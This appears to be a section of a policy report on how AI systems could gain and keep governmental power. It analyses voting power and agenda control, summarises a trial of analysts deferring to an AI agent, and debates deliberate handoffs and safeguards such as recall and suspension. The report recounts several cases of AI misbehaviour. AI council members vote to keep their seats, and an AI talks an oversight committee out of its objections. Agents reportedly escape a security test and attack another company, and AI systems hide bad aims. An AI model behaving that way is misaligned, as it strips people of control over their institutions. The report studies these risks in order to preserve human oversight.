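The last row of the table shows one council at what Moon and Boudreaux call the end state of agency erosion. In their model, a single minimal coalition is then decisive for all choices, and no other group can decide anything without it.

The number of minimal coalitions can mislead unless we also know who is in them. A jury of twelve that must be unanimous also has just one minimal coalition, but it includes all twelve jurors, and each can block a verdict. A single minimal coalition is alarming when it contains few or no humans, so all three metrics have to be read together.

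The "all choices" condition is also hard to meet. If AI systems held five of the nine seats, they would control the council, but a national parliament could still abolish their seats. A country would reach the end state only if one coalition also controlled parliament and any other body that could change the rules.

In a 2026 RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take power back once AI systems hold it. The systems would have to agree to return it, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated.

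Suppose that removing the AI members from the nine-member council takes five votes, like any other decision. With three AI members, five of the six humans can remove them. With four, all five humans have to agree, so one human who likes the arrangement can block their removal. With five, the four remaining humans cannot remove them without an AI member's vote.

*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) studies voting methods that a group also uses to decide whether to replace the method itself. It calls a method self-maintaining if no alternative can replace it that way. AI control of a council would be self-maintaining in this sense if the AI members always preferred to keep their power, but not if their designers had reliably built them to vote for their own removal on request. The coalition count is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from it whether the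 humans could regain control of the council.

### Deciding without a vote

Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest of the pathways, because people don't know about the options that an AI system has left out. A second small case shows how much this can matter. Nine human councillors have to choose a site for a library. There are three possible sites, and the councillors fall into three equal groups:

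- Three prefer the harbour, then the station, then the park.
- Three prefer the station, then the park, then the harbour.
- Three prefer the park, then the harbour, then the station.

The council has time to examine only two sites, and an AI system draws up the shortlist. In a vote between two sites, the harbour beats the station, the station beats the park, and the park beats the harbour, each time by six votes to three. The system has no vote, but it can produce any of the three results by choosing which two sites to shortlist, and a two-thirds majority of humans will have freely voted for whichever site wins.

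Preferences rarely form such a circle. If nine people ranked three options at random, a circle would form nearly 8% of the time. Usually one site would beat both others. The AI system could still keep that site off the shortlist and get the runner-up chosen, but it could not get the council to choose a site that loses to both others.

Sending a single proposal can be even more effective. The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this in 1978. Suppose a nine-member council spends £4 million a year on roads, and its middle member wants to spend £10 million. An AI system that drafts the budget proposes £15 million, and if the council rejects this, spending stays at £4 million. The proposal is £5 million away from what the middle member wants, while current spending is £6 million away, so she votes yes, as do the four members who want to spend more than she does. The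 council then spends £5 million more than its middle member wanted. Letting councillors propose amendments would remove most of this power, provided they had the time and knowledge to write them.

An analyst could try to include the AI system in the coalition count by treating it as a gatekeeper, so that a motion would need the system's approval as well as five votes. All 126 minimal coalitions would then include the system. It would have 256 swings, one for every group of five or more councillors, while each councillor would have 70. Its share of power would be 256 out of 886, or about 29%. But that figure measures only the system's ability to block motions, not how it steers the result through its choice of options, which is harder to measure.

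The Revolving Door Project, an American advocacy group critical of the Trump administration's use of AI, points out that AI tools now sort and categorise public comments when US agencies write rules. This does not mean that the tools have changed any rule, but if a tool filed 300 complaints about wheelchair access under "cost", an official who read only the summary might never learn that anyone had raised the subject. The agency could check for this by having people sort a random sample of the original comments and comparing their categories with the tool's.

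### Applying the model to a real government

Coalitions are easiest to count where a body votes under written rules, as on the board of Kazakhstan's wealth fund, and much harder to count in a ministry. In this report's first example, the minister who distributes money for flood defences is the only person who can sign the letters, so on paper she is a minimal coalition of one. An analyst who noticed that every decision starts with the AI system's ranking might count the minister and the system together. Another who noticed that she has never changed a draft might conclude that the system decides alone. Analysts studying the same office could therefore report that its minimal coalition is all human, half human or not human at all.

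The Banzhaf index also assumes that every combination of yes and no votes is equally likely, so it can overstate a bloc's influence. On the council with three AI seats, the AI bloc would settle the result in 50 of the 64 ways the six humans can vote, or 78%. If each human instead had a 90% chance of voting yes, as they might on routine business, the bloc would settle only about 11% of votes.

Counting votes can also greatly understate AI's influence. Suppose all nine councillors are human, but four of them always follow the same AI assistant. The formal count would include 126 minimal coalitions, all of them entirely human. But the four councillors would vote as a bloc, which has 75% of the power by the calculation above. The assistants planned for 83 Albanian deputies would have all the power over ordinary bills if those deputies always followed them.

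#### How often experts defer

A recent trial suggests that experts may defer to AI more often than they realise, though few people follow an assistant every time. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) questions the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions themselves. To test this assumption, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate a programme and recommend what to do with it (*Who’s Aligned to Whom?*). The programme was a fictional one that gave advice to farms, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report.

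The analysts had to make four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity. Each had two reasonable options, and a coin toss determined which one the agent would argue for. The agent had to argue honestly, and the analysts didn't know that it had a preference. They chose its option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. This means they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative.

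The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. Mediafax reports that 54% of analysts wanted to extend the programme to all farms when the agent favoured this, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. With only 50 people, that gap could be due to chance. But the earlier choices about method fed into the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences predicted 82% of the analysts' decisions to roll out or end the programme. Always guessing the more common decision would have been right 61% of the time.

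The analysts' accounts would have revealed little of this. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The trial shows that people can hold all the formal authority over a decision while a random choice inside the software largely determines what they choose. The 86% figure is not an estimate of how often civil servants defer to AI, because the trial used one task and one model, and the researchers had strengthened the agent's preferences to measure the effect. Following the agent may also have been sensible, since both options were defensible and an analyst with no strong view lost little by accepting either.

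### Simpler measures

Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions an AI system handles. None of these measures requires a coalition model. He thinks the direction of change matters most.

Override rates are easy to collect, since many systems already record them. But a low rate could mean either that officials defer or that the advice is good, as with the Polish job centres. An agency could find out by adding test files with known mistakes in the system's recommendations to an official's workload. An official who corrects 45 out of 50 mistakes is checking the system, while one who corrects five is mostly approving whatever it recommends.

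Test files work only for questions that have a right answer. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that research on overreliance usually assumes a right answer too, while experts increasingly spend their time on questions with several defensible answers. For those questions, an agency could record an official's view before she sees the AI's advice and check whether she changes it. According to Mediafax, analysts in the trial who had already stated a preference changed 60% of their choices when the agent argued for the other option, and only 6% when it agreed with them. The comparison matters because some people would change their minds anyway. Writing down a view first may also make an official more independent, so the measurement could reduce the deference it is meant to detect.

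The time allowed for review limits how much a person can check. If the flood minister has 40 minutes for a 400-page file, she has six seconds a page, which is enough to show without an experiment that she isn't reading it. Ample time is weaker evidence that she is in control, because analysts who used the agent in the trial took a median of 65 minutes and still adopted most of its preferences.

Counting the decisions that AI handles requires some judgement about which ones matter. A system that renews 10,000 parking permits has less power than one that decides 20 prison releases. Separating large decisions from small ones can also mislead. Anthropic's economic research on Claude Code finds that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. That division may not keep people in control, because in the trial most of the agent's influence came through decisions about how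 to do the analysis.

Neither these measures nor the coalition count would reliably show whether people could still do the work themselves. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models how human capability and delegation change over time, assuming that people need some capability and practice to learn and that they forget what they don't use. With settings for education, medicine, navigation and aviation, the model has a critical threshold for the loss of human capability. A council could keep all 126 of its all-human coalitions while its members went past such a threshold. Moon and Boudreaux therefore also want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, as well as minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions.

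RAND is developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new model might affect human decision-making, much as existing tests assess whether a model could help with a cyberattack. An audit would have to examine the office as well as the model, because the same model could score very differently in two ministries depending on who reads its advice, how much time they have and whether they can ask for other options. It would also need to avoid turning its measures into targets, since officials required to override 5% of recommendations could meet the quota by rejecting some at random.

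## Could a society hand decisions to AI on purpose and take them back?

A government could hand decisions to AI openly, after a debate and under rules for ending the arrangement. This differs from the unintended shifts that agency audits would look for, and some writers think it could turn out better than keeping humans in charge. Whether people could reverse it would depend on what they had handed over and who could still act without the system's help.

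### Trust and decisions

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios about the future of AI. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), he distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when AI systems could seriously harm them and they rely on the systems not to. They hand over decisions when the systems decide alone, or when a human formally approves each decision but in practice accepts whatever the systems recommend.

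A government can trust an AI system while still making the decisions itself. If an AI system writes all the software for a country's power grid and could hide a flaw that no engineer would find, ministers are trusting it with the electricity supply, even if they still choose which power stations to build. Handing over decisions without trust is easier on a small scale. A system could decide every application for a market stall while inspectors check each permit, and it could do little harm. Kokotajlo finds it hard to imagine a whole country doing this, because systems that made all the important decisions could probably also seize power unless people and other systems watched them extremely well. He therefore thinks of handing over decisions as a later stage, possibly much later.

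He compares it to a child king who relies on a grand vizier. The king's word is still law, but the vizier is the better guide to whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo's group, a human oversight committee keeps its formal authority over an AI system but stops objecting, because the system has patiently talked the committee out of every previous objection.

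One reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested a further category, "epistemic handoff", for a president who makes all her own decisions but bases them on an AI system's briefings. If the briefing on a border clash leaves out a ceasefire offer, she can choose freely, but only among the remaining options. An outsider trying to predict her choice would do better to study the briefing, so by Kokotajlo's test she has handed over the decision. Presidents have always depended on briefings, but a president who doubts one agency can ask another, ask an ally, or read a newspaper. If all of these sources relied on the same AI system, she would have no independent way to notice the missing offer.

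Another reader found both of Kokotajlo's terms vague. A company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, yet nobody says the shareholders have "handed off trust" to them. Almost any automated economy would depend on AI in the same way, so it would be hard to tell whether a government had kept a promise never to hand over trust. Kokotajlo accepts that both kinds of handoff come in degrees. LessWrong's entry on the subject lists more specific questions, such as which decisions the systems make, who knows about the arrangement and how easily people could reverse it. A legislature could write rules about these more easily than about trust.

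Kokotajlo expects powerful people to trust AI systems too early and hand decisions to them too late. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a security test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had made it public. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) later that month, Kokotajlo said developers cannot rely on fixing such faults as they appear, because a capable system with bad aims might hide those aims until it no longer needed to.

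### The case for a deliberate handoff

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues in detail for giving AI most of the important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought.

He argues that nearly every past society persecuted minorities, fought needless wars or tortured prisoners, and that it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid terrible moral mistakes. Developers could in principle make AI systems more honest and compassionate than people, as well as more intelligent. The systems would also be much faster, which would matter if technology changed too quickly for ministers to keep up.

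He wants these systems to be "morally reflective", meaning they consider moral arguments and sometimes change their aims as a result. An AI that preserved today's values forever would also preserve today's mistakes. He doubts that advice from such systems would be enough, because people tend to ignore moral advice they dislike. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong still eat it. People also start with the errors they least mind correcting, so the errors left for AI to point out will tend to be the ones they are most attached to.

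Bentham's Bulldog does not think today's AI systems are ready, partly because their preferences are inconsistent. He wants strong evidence that they have no hidden aims, tests of their ability in philosophy, and a record of good decisions in smaller jobs, such as running a company. He would also wait until they were vastly more intelligent than people before giving them most decisions. According to a LessWrong post, Greenblatt argues for handing over to systems that are only just capable enough, because they are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. His proposal mainly concerns AI companies, but a government would face the same choice. It would have to weigh the better decisions a more capable system would make if it were honest against the greater difficulty of catching it if it were dishonest.

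A government could also hand over decisions one task at a time. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes partial deference, in which people fully defer to AI on some tasks and keep control of others. A country might let an AI system set bus timetables for five years before considering letting one set hospital budgets.

#### Objections and replies

A handoff would take political power away from most people. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if digital minds came to outnumber humans, as Shulman and Bostrom imagine, denying them political rights would disenfranchise far more beings than a handoff would. Granting those rights could bring about the handoff. He also points out that voters already hand decisions to representatives. He proposes that humans keep the solar system while AI systems decide what to do with the rest of the universe.

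The argument about numbers depends on a huge population of digital minds existing and having a claim to vote, and nobody has established either. The comparison with representatives is weak because voters can remove a representative at the next election. Humans could keep the solar system only as long as the AI systems controlling everything around it honoured the agreement.

It would also be difficult to check whether a system was good at ethics. In a follow-up essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog concedes that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable and that success is not guaranteed. Philosophers could judge whether a system argued well, but they disagree about many of the conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog suggests handing over decisions only if models from several companies agree on a plan. That would make it harder for one company to bias the plan toward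 its own interests, but models trained on much the same text could all make the same mistake.

Some readers objected that whoever controls a system's software could rewrite its values after the handoff and so capture every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog answered that a system controlled by a company or government would presumably not be virtuous, and that he supports handing decisions only to virtuous systems. His answer gives governments a criterion for choosing a system but no way to detect whether someone has altered it after the handoff.

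He is less worried than his critics about whether a handoff could be undone. He argues that leaving power with humans also risks permanent mistakes, and that humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. But waiting is easier to reverse than a handoff, because people who regret waiting a year have lost that year but can still hand over power, while people who regret a handoff may need the AI's cooperation to recover their power. He accepts that an early handoff should come with a legal process for taking power back, similar to a constitutional convention.

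### Promises that nobody can break

Some handoffs would lose much of their purpose if people could easily reverse them. The AI Futures Project published an example in July 2026, a scenario that would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. *AI 2040* describes this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like it at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

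Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the systems share human values, AI would take over the "sovereignty layer" of government while humans kept the "policy layer". A president would still make day-to-day decisions, but if somebody attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear strike for no reason, the AI in control of the missiles would refuse.

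Human governments often abandon their promises. The post notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Kokotajlo suggests that rival countries might rely on well-designed AI systems to enforce agreements that neither would trust the other to keep. But if either government could switch the enforcer off, the agreement would be no firmer than before. In a podcast, Bentham's Bulldog and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether to keep a handoff reversible or "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens. A treaty could take a middle course by letting the governments cancel the arrangement only if both agree.

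Central banks already depend on a compromise of this kind. Britain gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997, partly because ministers are tempted to cut rates before an election. A 1998 Act lets the Treasury give the Bank orders in "extreme economic circumstances", but each order lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it. No government has used the power. In Turkey, where taking control back was much easier, the president dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. Official inflation passed 80% in 2022, and many economists blamed the low interest rates he had demanded.

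The Bank of England is an encouraging precedent for delegating a narrow task, but it is an easy case. Its officials cannot stop Parliament from changing the law, and many economists outside the Bank know how to set an interest rate.

### Would AI systems hand decisions back?

People might not have to force the issue. Cleo Nardo, who last edited LessWrong's entry on handoff, suggested in August 2026 that AI systems might return decisions to humans voluntarily, for several reasons:

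- They might conclude that the handoff was a mistake by human standards, perhaps because too few people had agreed to it or because people had overestimated the dangers that prompted it.
- They might have finished a limited job, such as defusing a crisis, and return control before the next stage.
- Continuing might require greater abilities, or work in unfamiliar conditions, and they might be unable to ensure that they would remain trustworthy.
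- They might have bad aims in general but still be honest about this and step aside. They might also notice harmful values spreading among AI systems and hand back control before the values reached them.

The first three reasons are plausible for systems that already want what people want. Only the fourth applies to systems that don't, and it assumes a convenient exception to their bad aims. So the systems that people would most need to remove are probably the least likely to leave voluntarily.

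Regents are a human precedent, since they rule for a monarch who cannot yet rule. Most regencies ended when the child came of age, but some regents and other caretakers kept power. Roger Mortimer ruled England with Queen Isabella in the name of her son Edward III, who became king at 14. Edward took power at 17 only because his friends entered Nottingham Castle at night and seized Mortimer. In Hungary, King Charles tried twice in 1921 to reclaim the throne. The regent, Miklós Horthy, refused to hand over power the first time, and troops stopped the second attempt.

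A public that has handed over its decisions would also probably become less capable of making them, unlike a child king, who grows more capable every year. Nardo concludes that societies should keep their human institutions during a handoff in case they need them again. A reply to Nardo's post argues that keeping the institutions is not enough, because officials who only review an AI's proposals may lose the ability to produce their own. Their comments could sound competent for years after they lost it, and nobody would have much reason to check while the AI performed well.

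### From rubber stamp to elected office

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe how people might give AI political authority step by step and never recover it. An "omnicidal" future is one in which all or almost all humans die. They present the story as plausible, not inevitable, and wrote it to help people prevent such outcomes.

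In the story, AI systems become much better than politicians at discussing policies with voters, winning debates and avoiding scandals. They cannot legally stand for election, so they advise politicians who practically promise to approve whatever the AI systems recommend. The economy improves, and people in many regions benefit. Some countries later give AI systems rights, and the systems run for office and win. The table compares these and later steps with what has happened so far.

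| Step in the story | Nearest precedent | What has not happened |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians rubber-stamp an AI adviser | Victor Miller's promise to follow VIC; Polish clerks who rarely changed a computer's result | A politician winning office on such a promise and keeping it |
| AI systems gain rights like those of humans | Saudi Arabia's announcement that the robot Sophia was a citizen | An AI system enforcing a right of its own in court |
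| AI systems win elections | Human stand-ins, who all lost; Diella's title in Albania | An AI system legally holding an elected post |
| Humans become a minority of voters | None | Any AI system voting in a public election |
| Farmland gives way to machines and most people starve | None | All of it |

The first step, deferring to AI, is the most realistic, since officials already defer to software in some offices. It does not automatically lead to the next step, giving AI rights. A politician who approves everything her AI adviser recommends gives it authority in practice but no rights, and she may be happy to keep it that way. Several American states, meanwhile, have ruled out AI personhood. Critch and Tsimerman suggest that people will come to see robots as friends and that developers will train many robots to argue for their own rights. This could happen, but their dates are guesses. They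 expect widespread debate about robots' rights by 2028 or 2029, and unions of robots joining the workforce as legal persons in 2030.

Until AI systems have votes, human voters could still reverse the process by replacing the politicians who defer to them.

### Safeguards and who could use them

A law that lets people take authority back achieves little unless somebody is able and willing to use it.

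#### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends an AI system's powers without anyone having to accuse the system of a fault. The Roman Republic limited its emergency dictators to six months, and the rule worked for centuries before Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 ended within the Act's two-year limit.

Expiry dates fail when renewal becomes routine or when whoever holds the power also controls renewal. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, had a four-year limit. A parliament with no opposition renewed it in 1937.

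Parliament, rather than the ministry that uses an AI system, should therefore decide whether to renew the system's authority. But if the flood ministry no longer employed anyone who could assess applications, letting the authority lapse would leave every town without money, so members of parliament would probably renew it however badly the system had performed.

#### Trained human staff

Most of the other safeguards depend on having staff who can still do the work. The county that replaced its 40 caseworkers with AI could have kept four of them. If each experienced caseworker could then train three newcomers a year, the county would have 16 caseworkers after one year of training and 64 after two, more than it needed. If it had kept none, it would first have to hire trainers from elsewhere, who could be hard to find if other counties had automated too.

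The four would have to decide some real cases from the beginning without seeing the AI's answer. Aviation has a similar problem. In 2013 the American regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it was concerned that constant use of automation could weaken their skills.

The agency's managers would control this safeguard and have a reason to drop it. The better the AI performed, the more the four salaries would look like waste. A legislature could protect the posts in law and have outsiders test the staff every year.

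#### Human vetoes

Bentham's Bulldog opposes human vetoes over systems that make better decisions than people. He notes that letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve Carlsen's play.

A made-up example shows when he is right. An AI system makes 100 proposals, 95 of them good. An official judges each one correctly 80% of the time and vetoes those she thinks are bad. On average, she blocks 19 good proposals and 4 bad ones. If a good proposal does as much good as a bad one does harm, the country would be better off without her veto. The veto is worth having only if a bad proposal does more than 4.75 times (19/4) as much harm as a good one does good.

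A veto therefore makes most sense for decisions that could go disastrously wrong, such as starting a war or closing the last hospital in a region. The chess comparison also depends on everyone agreeing on the aim. Carlsen and the beginner both want to win, but an official may veto a proposal because her aim differs from the system's, and nobody has shown that hers is wrong.

A veto fails when the official has no time to review the proposal, cannot understand it, or gives up, as the committee in *AI 2027* did. Advisers who did not use the same AI would help her form her own view.

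#### Minimum human participation

Moon and Boudreaux propose minimum levels of human participation. A rule could, for example, make a decision valid only if at least five humans voted for it, and anyone affected by a decision that broke the rule could ask a court to cancel it. But the rule would do little if all five humans followed the same AI assistant's advice.

It would be more useful for decisions about the AI itself. On the nine-member council, one human who sided with the four AI members could block their removal. If the law required only a majority of the human members, three of the five could remove them.

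#### Recall votes

A recall vote would let the public remove an AI officeholder before its term ended. Its chances would depend heavily on who could vote. If AI systems held a share *s* of all votes and all opposed the recall, it would pass only if the share of human voters in favour exceeded

0.5 / (1 − *s*).

If AI systems held a fifth of the votes, 62.5% of humans would have to support the recall, and if they held two-fifths, about 83% would. Once AI systems held half the votes, the recall could not pass even if every human supported it. A constitution could reserve recall votes for humans, but it would have to do so before AI systems had enough votes to stop the change. If some AI systems had an equal claim to citizenship, excluding them would also be hard to justify.

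A recall can also fail because voters never learn of a problem, or because an AI officeholder talks them out of their complaints. Banning the officeholder from contacting voters during the recall campaign would reduce the second danger. Voters would also need to know who would take over immediately if the recall succeeded.

#### Suspending the system

A suspension is quicker than a recall and needs only one body to act. Albania's Constitutional Court included suspension in its principles. The power to suspend should belong to a court or regulator with access to the machines, because the ministry that relies on the system will be slow to stop it, and the company that sells it even slower. If the machines are in another country, an order to switch them off may not work, though the government could still stop following the system's instructions.

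Plan A includes a physical version of this safeguard for an earlier stage. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal between the United States and China collapsed, he would want the countries to destroy the data centres built since it began. Otherwise a new race to superintelligence would start with far more computing power than the old one. Governments would need to arrange this beforehand, because they would be destroying extremely valuable property when they trusted each other least.

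Most suspensions would be difficult because the government would depend on the system. If only an AI system can pay pensions, a judge who suspends it leaves pensioners without money, so she will hesitate even when she suspects tampering. A government could measure this dependence by switching the system off for one unannounced day every few months and counting how many pensions its staff managed to pay.
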